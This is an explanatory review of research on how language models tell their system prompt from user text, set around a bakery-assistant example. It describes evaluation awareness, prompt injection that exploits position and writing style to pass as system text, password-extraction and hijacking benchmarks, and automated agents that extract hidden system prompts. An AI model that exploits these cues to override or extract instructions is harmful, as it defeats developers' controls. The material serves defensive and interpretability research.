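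One part of SAD gives a model a text and asks whether it comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) both use this part. A system prompt could be one of the clues, but a model can answer correctly without knowing who wrote each part of the text. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b appeared less aware of being tested when it was given either of two other chat templates instead of its default. A change of format can therefore lower a score on self-knowledge even when the question stays the same.

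### Learned phrases

The main objection to all such tests is that a model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorized the right sentences. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and concluded that memorization still confounds self-knowledge tests. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" on the evidence, partly because the study with the soundest methods found evidence against it. The rating became "highly implausible" when they scored the studies more strictly, and could have become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

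In Šekrst's experiments, the post-trained OLMo model seems to have learned which reply suits which kind of request, without having a single view of itself. When she asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 replies. When she told it to set aside its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described an ordinary human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning.

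She argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for its content only if "I" refers to that model and the state it describes helped produce the statement. Nobody can check whether the second condition holds for consciousness, but a researcher can easily check it for a system prompt by changing Mondays to Tuesdays in the bakery's prompt and seeing whether the assistant's account of its instructions changes too. The researcher can also delete the system message. If the assistant still says "I have a system prompt, but I can't share it", the phrase does not depend on its context.

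Passing this test would not fully answer the objection, because an assistant would also report every change correctly if it had learned to say "My system prompt says that ..." and then copy whatever comes first in the conversation. Putting the customer's old leaflet first would reveal this, since the assistant would then report the leaflet as its system prompt.

Unfamiliar questions are harder to answer with a stock sentence. A customer could ask whether she could have written the line about half-price bread herself, whether another customer would receive the same line, or whether the shop could change it tomorrow. The answers follow from what a system prompt is, and few post-training examples are likely to contain them. If an assistant correctly answered these questions about the developer's lines and gave different answers about the leaflet, learned phrases would be an unlikely explanation.

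## How does a model tell the system message from other text?

An assistant can treat the bakery's instructions differently from the customer's leaflet only if something in the context distinguishes them. In an ordinary conversation, the cues are role tags, position and style. These nearly always occur together, so a model could rely on any one of them and do well in training. To find out which ones it uses, researchers have to vary them separately, for example by putting the same words under a different tag or further from the start of the context.

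Models learn in training to give the system message precedence (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They might learn a rule about tags, or a rule about something that usually accompanies tags.

### Training a model to separate roles

A model can seem to distinguish between roles when it doesn't. Wang, Jiang and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), using a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained on examples of ranked instructions modeled on those of Wallace and colleagues. They gave a chatbot a system message restricting what it could discuss, then added a sentence that lifted the restriction, either in the user's message or in the system message.

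A model that tracks roles should refuse less often when the sentence lifting the restriction is in the developer's system message than when it is in the user's message. The original GPT-3.5 did so, refusing 74% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. The training was supposed to widen this gap but nearly closed it, with rates of 99.2% and 99.8% afterward. Refusing is not clearly wrong when a developer's message contradicts itself, but after the training, the placement of the sentence made almost no difference to how often the model refused.

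To study the problem without attacks in the training data, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 further examples based on 50 system instructions. In each example, the user's text could be read either as input for the system's task or as a separate request. For instance, the system instruction might be to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

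They then tested the model on a different task, in which the system message told it to check a password and the user's message tried to get around the check. Across four test sets, the original Llama resisted at most 10% of these attacks, while the trained model resisted between 33% and 90%. The trained model had seen no attacks in this training, so it could not have learned to recognize them there. The result is consistent with the model having learned to tell the roles apart, but does not prove it.

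### Task type and closeness to the start

Wang and colleagues found evidence against that conclusion when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples and the model's replies stayed largely the same. The model seemed to have learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, wherever they appeared. At the bakery, a model with this habit might obey an order in the customer's leaflet because the order resembled its training instructions.

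Adding swapped examples to the training, in which the task appeared in the user's message and the model had to ignore it, made the model much more resistant to such instructions. But when the researchers put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, the model often followed the user instead. In one version of the password test, its success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the main instruction.

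The added sentences had some meaning of their own, so Wang and colleagues tried two ways to change only the main instruction's distance from the start. One was to insert meaningless filler. The other was to raise the instruction's position IDs, the numbers that represent each token's place in the sequence. This made the model process the instruction as if it were further from the start, without changing the words or role tags. With both methods, the model gradually stopped treating the instruction as one it had to follow.

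Wang and colleagues infer that the model gave special status to the text nearest the start and treated all later text alike, whether it came from the system or the user. They suspect that pretraining makes models very good at marking the first tokens of a text, but that role tags are too rare in pretraining data for models to mark them as strongly.

This would explain how an assistant could report a leaflet as its system prompt if the leaflet came first. But Wang and colleagues measured which instructions models followed, and a model might correctly identify who wrote each instruction and still follow the wrong one. Their training was also far smaller than the post-training of a commercial assistant, which includes system messages of many lengths and styles. The experiment is good evidence that training on examples of correct behavior doesn't necessarily teach a model to use the tags, but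 it doesn't show that deployed assistants have the same two shortcuts.

### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues proposed to strengthen the difference between the roles by changing how the model receives the input. If the last token of the system message has position *k*, the first token of the user's message would normally have position *k* + 1. They gave it position

> k + 1 + d

and numbered the following tokens from there, with *d* set to 256 or 512. Suppose that the bakery's system message ends at position 45 and *d* is 512. The customer's question would then start at position 558 instead of 46, with no extra text in between. Every token of the user's message carries a trace of this gap, whereas a role tag stands only at the edge of the message.

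The table gives the percentage of hostile inputs that Llama resisted. Gandalf and TensorTrust are online games in which players try to make a model reveal a password or let them in without it. "Retrained tags" means the training also adjusted the model's internal vectors for the role markers.

| Test set | Original model | First training | First training, retrained tags | First training, position gap | Swapped examples added |
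|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

Retraining the tags barely helped. The position gap helped a lot on one test set, helped a little on two others, and hurt slightly on the fourth. In Google's Gemma-2-9b, the gap raised resistance from 70% to 92% on TensorTrust extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. Gemma's own template has no system role, so it needed a modified one. The gap hardly changed Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks, which was 98% without it and 96–97% with it.

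In this comparison, swapped examples helped more than the gap, and on their own they brought Llama to 96% and 72% on the two TensorTrust sets. Adding the gap to training with swapped examples made both Llama and Gemma less dependent on closeness to the start, perhaps by giving them another positional cue to rely on instead of the tags. A user cannot imitate this cue by writing in a certain style, because the application's software sets it.

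### One text in three roles

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, varied only the role of a text, so that style and position could not serve as cues. They wrote 150 descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens each, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. None contained instructions, role names, "I" or "you". They then used each model's chat template to present the same text as an assistant, user or system message at the start of a conversation.

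For each layer of a model, the researchers measured the distance *D* between its internal states for the same text in two roles, and calculated the ratio

> R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

If the three versions are equally far apart, R is 1. A small R means the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out almost equally far apart, with an R of 0.98. After the first layer, the R of the message text is 0.26, so the user and system versions are about a quarter as far from each other as from the assistant version.

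Li and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. In 13 of them, the assistant version was distinct in at least 80% of the texts at some layer after the first third. They call this distinction a self-index because the assistant's messages in a conversation are the model's own, although here the researchers wrote the text.

They then asked each model whether it, the user or the system had written the message. Seven models recognized their own messages, answering "you" clearly more often for assistant messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. None of the 12 models without the mark recognized their own messages. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 models with the mark would be only 0.004.

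Six models had an internal mark that distinguished roles but did not use it to answer. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the mark at every layer, but without a reasoning step, its probability of answering "you" was 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for others. An internal difference between roles therefore does not prove that a model can report that difference.

### User and system are harder to tell apart

The contrast between user and system was much weaker in Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues measured how much of the difference between two versions of a message remained in its last third, compared with its first third. The difference between the model's own message and the others kept 0.99 of its size. The difference between user and system kept 0.50, not far above the 0.39 kept when one ordinary word was changed in a sentence before the message, such as "hospital" to "school".

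These messages were only about 60 tokens long, and many system prompts run to thousands. Over a longer prompt, the difference might level off, or it might fade almost completely. The bakery's three lines are short enough for some of the difference to remain at the end.

Changing the tag from "user" to "system" still altered the models' next-token predictions more than changing an ordinary word did, by median factors of 1.2 to 2.9 in different groups of models. In the 12 models without a self-index, predictions for the user and system versions differed about twice as much as those for the assistant version and whichever of the other two was closer to it. The weak contrast in Qwen3.8-27B therefore partly reflects how strongly that model marks its own messages, and other models may separate user and system better.

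Formatting can also contribute to what looks like an effect of role. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and tested the model without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10, so in that mode the model had relied mostly on the extra formatting. Two other models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, showed the effect without such formatting.

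Chat templates format the system message differently. One model in the study receives the system text at the start of the input with no role marker, and another receives it inside a pair of special tags. OpenAI's gpt-oss template places it under a heading for instructions. A finding about "the system tag" in one model family may not hold for another, because the tags have little in common except their purpose.

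### Editing the mark

A difference inside a model might be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the mark and looked at the model's answers. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the internal states differed most when the same text appeared as an assistant message rather than a user message. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers that make up an internal state.

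In one edit, called removal, they ran the model on its own message but replaced the values along these directions with those from the user version. The text, the tags and everything else about the states stayed the same. The opposite edit, installation, gave a user message the values from the model's own message. The table gives the rate of "you" before the edits and how much of the gap between the two kinds of message each edit closed. A figure above 100% means the edit overshot.

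| Model | "You" for own message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% |
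| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every case, but the success of installation varied widely. Editing eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15. The edited models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

The mark also affected behavior when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of a message announced having chosen a secret number, and the model had to act as the chooser if the message was its own and as the guesser otherwise. For gpt-oss-20b under one set of rules, removing the mark lowered the share of games in which the model acted as the chooser by 53 percentage points, and installing it raised that share by 56 points. In other models, some edits had no effect, but none shifted the role in the wrong direction.

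This is causal evidence that the models use the mark to tell "mine" from "not mine". It is much weaker evidence about how they tell "system" from "user", because the researchers fitted the directions to the difference between assistant and user messages and scored only how often the model answered "you". Exchanging the user and system values in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models raised the rate of "you" by at most 0.10, so swapping one outside source for another did little to make the models claim authorship. But the exchange could have made a model attribute a user's message to the system, and the score would not have shown it.

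The question included "the system" as an option, and Li and colleagues released the models' answers with their other data. Counting how often each model correctly chose "the system" would quickly show whether any of them can name the source of a system message from its tag alone.

### Style without tags

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied what happens when a text's style and tags disagree. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information the activations carry. To make the training data, they copied each passage of ordinary web text five times and wrapped each copy in the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. Since the copies had the same words, a probe could only learn how the tags affected the activations.

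The probe gives each token a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues applied it to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, including the model's reasoning before each reply. They ran the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one pair of user tags. For each kind of text, the table gives the average probability of its original role.

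| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags made almost no difference. When everything was tagged as user text, the probe still scored the reasoning 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The probe had learned only from tags, but it also responded to passages that read like reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in largely the same way.

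Wording affected the reasoning score. In one test, passages in the style of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning had an average score of 79%. Rewriting them fully in ordinary prose while keeping the argument lowered the score to 20%. Changing only the clipped sentence structure lowered it to 42%, and replacing only the phrase "The user", which this model often uses to begin its reasoning, lowered it to 65%.

A larger test with 200 conversations and four models showed a similar pattern. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, the average user score in gpt-oss-20b fell only from 99.7% to 87.6%, while the tool score rose from 0.0% to 9.3%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the user score fell from 83.6% to 75.7% and the tool score rose from 4.1% to 19.5%. The tags had some effect in all four models, but much less than the text's style did. Ye and colleagues also found that hostile text succeeds more often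 when a probe gives it a high score for a trusted role.

### Position and the system role

A model seems to identify system text by its position, as it identifies text in other roles by its style. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags and shuffled the turns. They inserted a correctly tagged system message at the 100th token and used the probe for gpt-oss-20b to measure the system score at each position. Untagged text near the start scored close to 100% as system text. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Even when the system message came first, its score fell quickly from one token to the next.

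The rapid fall fits Li and colleagues' finding in Qwen3.8-27B, where the difference between user and system halved along the message. The near-100% score for untagged opening text fits the shortcut in Wang and colleagues' trained models. Together, these three different methods, applied to different models, make position a serious candidate for the main cue.

But the test inserted a system message in the middle of a conversation, and gpt-oss-20b normally receives one only at the start. The model may have learned that the system tag matters there without learning a consistent way to treat it elsewhere. The inserted text was OpenAI's standard message beginning "You are ChatGPT". Since gpt-oss receives a developer's own instructions in a separate message, the score measured something closer to "OpenAI's opening message" than to "system prompt". Ye and colleagues ran this test on only one model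 and leave others to future work.

A probe that must divide its probability among a few roles can also give a confident answer for text that has no role. Untagged words at the start of the context may get a high system score because they resemble system text more than text from the other roles. Ye and colleagues have some evidence that the score is related to behavior. In 160 conversations where the system and user messages conflicted, they used the ratio of the system and user scores to predict which instruction the model would follow. Given one conversation in which the model followed the user's instruction and one in which it didn't, this method would rank them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the number of tokens and 50% for guessing.

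### Do the tags matter?

Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries break down inside the model, while Li and colleagues found that some models use a role mark to answer questions. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b. In Li and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b answered "you" for 78% of its own messages and for none of the user or system messages. The words were identical across roles, so the model must have used the tags or the formatting that goes with them.

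The most likely reason for the difference is the text each study used. Li and colleagues used bland descriptions that could have come from anyone, so the template was the only cue. Ye and colleagues used passages whose style strongly suggested a particular role, and the style outweighed the tag. But Ye and colleagues' method depends on the tags affecting neutral text, because otherwise the probe would have had nothing to learn. A model may therefore combine the cues and rely on the tags most when the other cues are weak.

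The studies also examined different tokens. Ye and colleagues measured only the tokens between the role tags. Li and colleagues restricted their edits to certain tokens in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models and found that the models read the self-index mainly at the markers that close a message. If a model stores the source of a message there, a probe of the message text could miss it. Nobody has checked whether this also applies to the source "system".

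*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared how well five models followed the same block of rules in the system message and at the start of the user's message, with the system message empty in the second case. Placement measurably changed how often four of them followed the rules, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Haiku followed them 6.6 percentage points more often when they were in the user's message, and Gemini Flash 8.7 points less often. The rules came early in both cases, so these models probably responded to the tags, though some templates might also have inserted a default system message when none was given. Mu and colleagues likewise found that models good at following constraints in a user message are not always good at following them in a system message.

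All of this suggests that the tag helps the bakery's assistant identify its system prompt, and that the position and wording of the three lines may help more. In a normal conversation these cues agree, so the assistant can identify the prompt without anyone knowing which cue it used. Identification is harder when a customer opens the conversation with a leaflet that begins "You are the assistant of Hazel Street Bakery". The leaflet's position and wording then both suggest that it is the system prompt, and only the tag identifies it as the customer's.

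### A direct test on system prompts

None of these experiments asked a model to pick out its system prompt. A direct test would vary the three cues separately and record whether the model identifies the text. The bakery's instructions could appear in a system or a user message, at the start or after a long passage, and as orders or as a plain description of the shop's rules. This gives eight combinations. The log-odds of identification, where P is the probability that the model calls the text its system prompt, would then be

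> log [P / (1 − P)] = a + b × tag + c × position + e × style + interactions

Each cue counts as 1 when it favors a system prompt and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant identifies the text 90% of the time when all the cues are present, 80% when only the system tag is missing and 50% when only the early position is missing. The log-odds are 2.20, 1.39 and 0. Losing the tag lowers the log-odds by 0.81 and losing the early position lowers them by 2.20, so position would be the stronger cue in this example. The interaction terms are necessary because the tag may matter a lot for bland text and hardly at all for text with a strong style.

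Moving the system message is awkward because several chat templates do not keep one that comes after a user message. The researcher could instead leave it at the start and put other text before the bakery's lines within it, or change the position numbers of those lines as Wang and colleagues did. In the user condition, a neutral system message of fixed length would stop the template from inserting its default.

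Experiments also need system prompts with varied wording. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 20 system prompts in 17 models, all under the correct system tag. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's category from the activations at every layer, but some categories affected the models' processing much more than others. In the 14 smaller models, persona instructions noticeably changed an average of 50.3% of the layers, while safety instructions changed 7.3%, hardly more than minimal prompts did. A researcher who used only persona prompts might find a strong internal signal and mistake the persona's effect for recognition of a system prompt.

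The questions should test naming and locating separately. To test naming, the researcher would point to a passage and ask who wrote it, counting both "the developer" and "the system" as correct for a system message. To test locating, she would put a second passage of the same length and style in the user's message and ask which of the two is the system prompt. The model should also be allowed to answer "neither", because otherwise it could score well by always choosing the more official-looking text.

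To get causal evidence, she could adapt Li and colleagues' edits. She would find the directions along which the same text differs when it is a system message rather than a user message, including at the markers that close the message, and swap the values. If the assistant then attributed the bakery's lines to the customer and the leaflet to the bakery, but still answered questions about bread and opening hours correctly, the model would be using that difference to identify its system prompt. If the answers stayed the same, either the model relies on position and style, or it stores the source somewhere the edit did not reach. Repeating the edit with the passages in the opposite order would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that relies on position would change its answer.

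## What do models produce when there is no system prompt to disclose?

A model with no system prompt in its context has none to copy. If it produces one anyway when asked, the text must have come from its weights, and the model either memorized it in training or made up something plausible. Asking for a system prompt when there is none is therefore a useful test, because it rules out copying and leaves memorization and invention as explanations.

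Users of a commercial model see only part of its context, so they can rarely be sure there is no system prompt. The best-documented case became clear only because the developer confirmed where the text came from.

### A training document presented as a system message

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Richard Weiss asked it for its system message. In his account, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), Weiss says he was used to Claude models making up sections at the start of this message. This time, several answers included a section called "soul_overview", which struck him as unusually specific. He asked for that section, and the model produced a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character, values and priorities.

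Weiss at first thought the model might have invented the text. He then regenerated one response ten times and found that the only difference was a dropped parenthetical. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Reddit users also got passages with identical wording. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Weiss concluded the text was "compressed" into the model's weights rather than supplied as a system prompt.

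On 2 December 2025, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document. She wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good output. She added that the versions people had extracted were not always completely accurate, though most were close to the original.

Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Anthropic was still revising the text when Weiss found it, and the published version is about two and a half times as long as the one he found, so comparing the two would not show exactly how well the model had remembered its training text.

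Claude reproduced the soul overview well but was wrong about where it was. In the bakery example, this would be like the assistant reciting the shop's staff handbook, which it had read in training, as part of the three lines in its context. This is an unusual kind of invented prompt because the text was real and only its place in the context was invented.

The model's name for the document also seems to have come from training. Askell explained that people at Anthropic had started calling it the "soul doc" and that Claude had evidently picked up the name. Weiss had asked only for the system message, so the name did not come from his request.

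It is less clear why the model treated the document as part of its system message, and Askell's statement doesn't settle the question. The document describes an assistant and ranks its priorities, as a system prompt might, so a request for a system prompt could easily lead the model to reproduce it. Anthropic might also have started some training examples with the text, which would have taught the model to expect it there.

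### What do matching answers prove?

Weiss's ten regenerations were good evidence that the model had not made up the text afresh each time. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so a long answer comes out the same way twice only if nearly every token is almost certain. Suppose a response is 1,000 tokens long and the model has a 0.999 probability of choosing the same token as before at each step. The chance that ten new responses all match the first is

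> 0.999^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 0.00005

With a probability of 0.9999 per token, the chance rises to about 0.37. Ten nearly identical responses therefore suggest that the model gave almost every token a probability very close to 1.

But a model can be this sure of a text because it is copying it or because it has memorized it. The context-dependence score would distinguish between the two, which matching answers do not, because a memorized text stays likely even when it is not in the context.

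Some settings also make matching answers easy to get. If the software always chooses the most likely token, the model will repeat even an invented prompt almost unchanged. Regenerating a response keeps the earlier part of the conversation, which may already contain some of the text or a list of its sections. Matching passages from Reddit users were better evidence in this respect because those users had started their own conversations.

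Matching answers can also share a mistake, since Claude could have learned a sentence slightly wrong and repeated the error all ten times. According to The Decoder, Weiss assembled the full document from several instances of the model, so the ten regenerations of one response may not have covered all of it.

### Forty-one models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) later used consistency to judge recovered prompts on a much larger scale. In *Just Ask*, they built an automated agent that tried to recover the system prompts of 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Their results describe the models as of January 2026.

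For most of these models, they had no official prompt to compare with the answers. They instead measured how well the answers agreed with one another, using a second model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Two texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The similarity of texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their lists, written as vectors **a** and **b**:

> sim(A, B) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

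A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues averaged two such scores, one for answers to the same kind of request and one for answers to different kinds. They counted a prompt as recovered if the average was at least 0.7.

By this standard, they recovered a prompt from all 41 models. The number would have been 30 with a threshold of 0.80, and 19 with a threshold of 0.85.

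They also graded the recovered prompts. Only 2% were verbatim, which corresponds to one model, xAI's Grok. They classed another 29% as strong semantic matches, which had detailed rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were weak semantic matches, which gave the model's identity and some generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that most models have learned in training to describe their behavior instead of quoting their instructions. This is plausible, since OpenAI, for example, asks its models to keep the exact wording private. A model that followed such a rule would paraphrase its prompt even if it could copy it word for word.

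But a model with no system prompt could give the same kind of answer. It will have learned in post-training to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and it may have learned its name. When asked for its instructions, it could write this as a prompt. Two-thirds of the answers contained little more than a name and general instructions to be helpful and refuse certain requests.

The recovered texts also resembled one another. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 46 of them, including five from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and found that 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% truthfulness. They take this as evidence that the industry has converged on the same principles for its system prompts. If many of the texts were self-descriptions, the similarity would instead show that the models had learned similar things about themselves.

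### Was there a prompt to recover?

The paper's appendix lists the name, release date and architecture of each of the 41 models, but not whether it had a system prompt, which makes the answers harder to interpret. The agent used an API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to a model and normally supply their own system prompt. Anthropic, for instance, states that updates to the system prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to its API, but this does not rule out the API adding some other text.

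The records of individual conversations are also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.5 first described its identity and principles but denied having a verbatim document. Zheng and colleagues recorded this as a partial success and continued until they had what they considered a comprehensive answer. Claude's denial was accurate if it had no system prompt, but their procedure could not count "there is no system prompt" as the right answer.

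For GPT-5.2-codex, the output recorded as a success was a template that the conversation treated as a fictional example. Zheng and colleagues believe it mirrored the real prompt. It might have, but a model can write a convincing example of a system prompt without having one.

This also affects their explanation of why models differ. Their agent needed an average of 4.8 turns for models with private weights, 2.4 for models with public weights and 1.3 for versions that other people had trained further. They attribute the gap to companies with private models investing more in safety. But a model that accurately reported having no instructions would also have taken more turns.

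### Eleven wrong developers

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which is the clearest sign that some answers did not come from a system prompt. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek, and four named Anthropic, with some models naming more than one company. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", and ByteDance's UI-TARS named Alibaba Cloud.

A company is unlikely to write a system prompt that credits a competitor with its model, so the competitor's name could have come from training instead. If a developer trains a model on text that ChatGPT wrote, the model may learn to answer questions about who made it as ChatGPT does. Zheng and colleagues give essentially this explanation, which they call contamination, but they do not consider that if a model's weights supplied the developer's name, the weights could also have supplied the rest of the recovered text.

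The confused models then received further kinds of request. Six never named the right developer, and two sometimes did. The other three corrected themselves when told which company's API they were running on, which suggests that one statement in the context was enough to change their answers. A system prompt that named the developer would probably have had the same effect, so these three models may not have had such a prompt.

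The answer could also depend on how the agent asked. StepFun's Step3 named DeepSeek for three kinds of request, OpenAI for a fourth, and StepFun for only one. Microsoft's Phi-4 named OpenAI once and Microsoft otherwise. A system prompt stating the developer's name would have been the same each time.

Even so, Step3 passed the consistency test with a score of 0.77. Arcee's Trinity Mini, which named both OpenAI and DeepSeek, scored 0.876, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5. A single name has little effect on a similarity score for a whole text, so answers can count as consistent even when they name different makers.

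The wrong names show only that part of each answer came from somewhere other than an accurate prompt in the context. They don't prove that these models had no system prompt, because a prompt could have omitted the developer's name and left the model to fill it in.

### Checks against known prompts

Zheng and colleagues anticipated the objection that the recovered text might be made up, and they compared some of it with prompts they could verify. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the text recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. Other people had already extracted Claude Code's prompts from the installed software. One of the recovered prompts had a similarity of 0.94 to the extracted version and contained the same restrictions on changing files. The similarity was 0.872 for Gemini CLI, a coding tool whose source code is public.

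These checks are good evidence that the method can recover a prompt that exists. But they only covered products that had a prompt, so they don't show what the method returns when there is none. It could still return text that looks like a prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also checked the recovered prompts against OpenAI's published account of how models should rank instructions. They report that 91% of the prompts explicitly stated priorities, as that account would predict, but their full results mark a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. A model could also have learned about such rankings from public documents or its own post-training, so finding one in an answer is weak evidence that the answer reproduces a real prompt.

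They also placed prompts in the context themselves. In one experiment, they gave four models the same 1,168-token prompt, and the recovered versions had similarity scores between 0.727 and 0.812 when compared with the original. This was a fair test of recovery, although it used fewer attempts than the main experiment.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast a prompt each and measured how closely the answers matched it. Without any instruction to keep the prompt private, the average similarity was 0.719. But the researchers had written these prompts from the models' own earlier answers, so a model that described itself the same way again would match its prompt even if it ignored it. The experiment therefore cannot separate copying from recall.

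### How much is consistency worth?

In their validation, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency of the answers and similarity to the known prompt, and concluded that high consistency reliably indicates an accurate recovery. However, they measured the correlation over conversations of several turns, and both scores may have changed together as the agent collected more text. Every conversation also had a known system prompt, so the correlation doesn't measure how consistent the answers would be without a system prompt.

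The two scores can also differ even when they are highly correlated. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5's answers agreed with one another at 0.874. When it had a known prompt in its context, its answers matched that prompt at only 0.600. These are different comparisons, but they show why agreement between answers is a poor substitute for agreement with a prompt.

Bayes' rule gives the value of a consistent answer as evidence that a prompt exists:

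> odds after the test = odds before × P(consistent | prompt) / P(consistent | no prompt)

Suppose a model is as likely to have a system prompt as not, and that models with a prompt always pass the test. If 10% of models without a prompt also pass, a pass raises the probability of a prompt from 50% to about 91%. If 90% of models without a prompt pass, it rises only to about 53%. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often models without a prompt pass.

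The paper's worked example suggests that generic content could produce a high similarity score. Its two answers both describe an assistant from "Company Y" as helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with illegal activities, and have a similarity score of 0.891. Almost any chatbot could write both answers from what it learned in training. Comparing the answers of different companies' models would show how much of the score comes from such generic content.

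Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known prompt, consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy. The scores themselves are also in some doubt. According to the note to the full results, the researchers recorded agreement between repeated answers for only two models and agreement across different kinds of request for 32, but the table gives both figures for all 41.

### An empty field is not an empty context

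Leaving the system message blank doesn't always ensure that a model has no system prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt, and it gave the correct date, 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French.

The model could not have learned that answer in training, because OpenAI had finished training it before that day. The date must have been in the context, and Willison had not put it there. His own system prompt did not replace the hidden text.

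The evidence for the rest of the hidden text is weaker. Another user, Tommy Hughes, recovered a longer version that included the date, some formatting rules and a setting that limited answer length to 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm it directly, but when he asked GPT-5 about the setting by name, it gave a value of about 3. Similar text had also leaked from ChatGPT before. He thinks the longer version is probably accurate. The matching number supports him, though a model that tends to give short answers might have guessed it.

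An anecdote about gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with public weights, shows the opposite mistake. A newsletter writer called andersonbcdefg tried a gpt-oss model on Amazon's Bedrock service, with the system prompt field empty every time. In one conversation the model behaved like a rude, unrestricted chatbot. In others it behaved like a humble farmer or a conspiracy theorist, or seemed to be following an odd rule about the first letter of each word.

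The writer first accused Amazon of inserting random system prompts and hiding them from users. After discussing it with other practitioners, he decided that the model more likely had no developer message and was inventing one. The variation between conversations fits this, because one fixed hidden prompt would not have produced both a farmer and a conspiracy theorist. But he had only a few conversations as evidence, and he couldn't see what Amazon's software had sent to the model.

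If he was right, a model can follow an invented prompt even when no one asks to see it. One possible reason is that many of gpt-oss's training examples began with a developer message that assigned a role. Without such a message, the model might have continued as if one of those roles applied.

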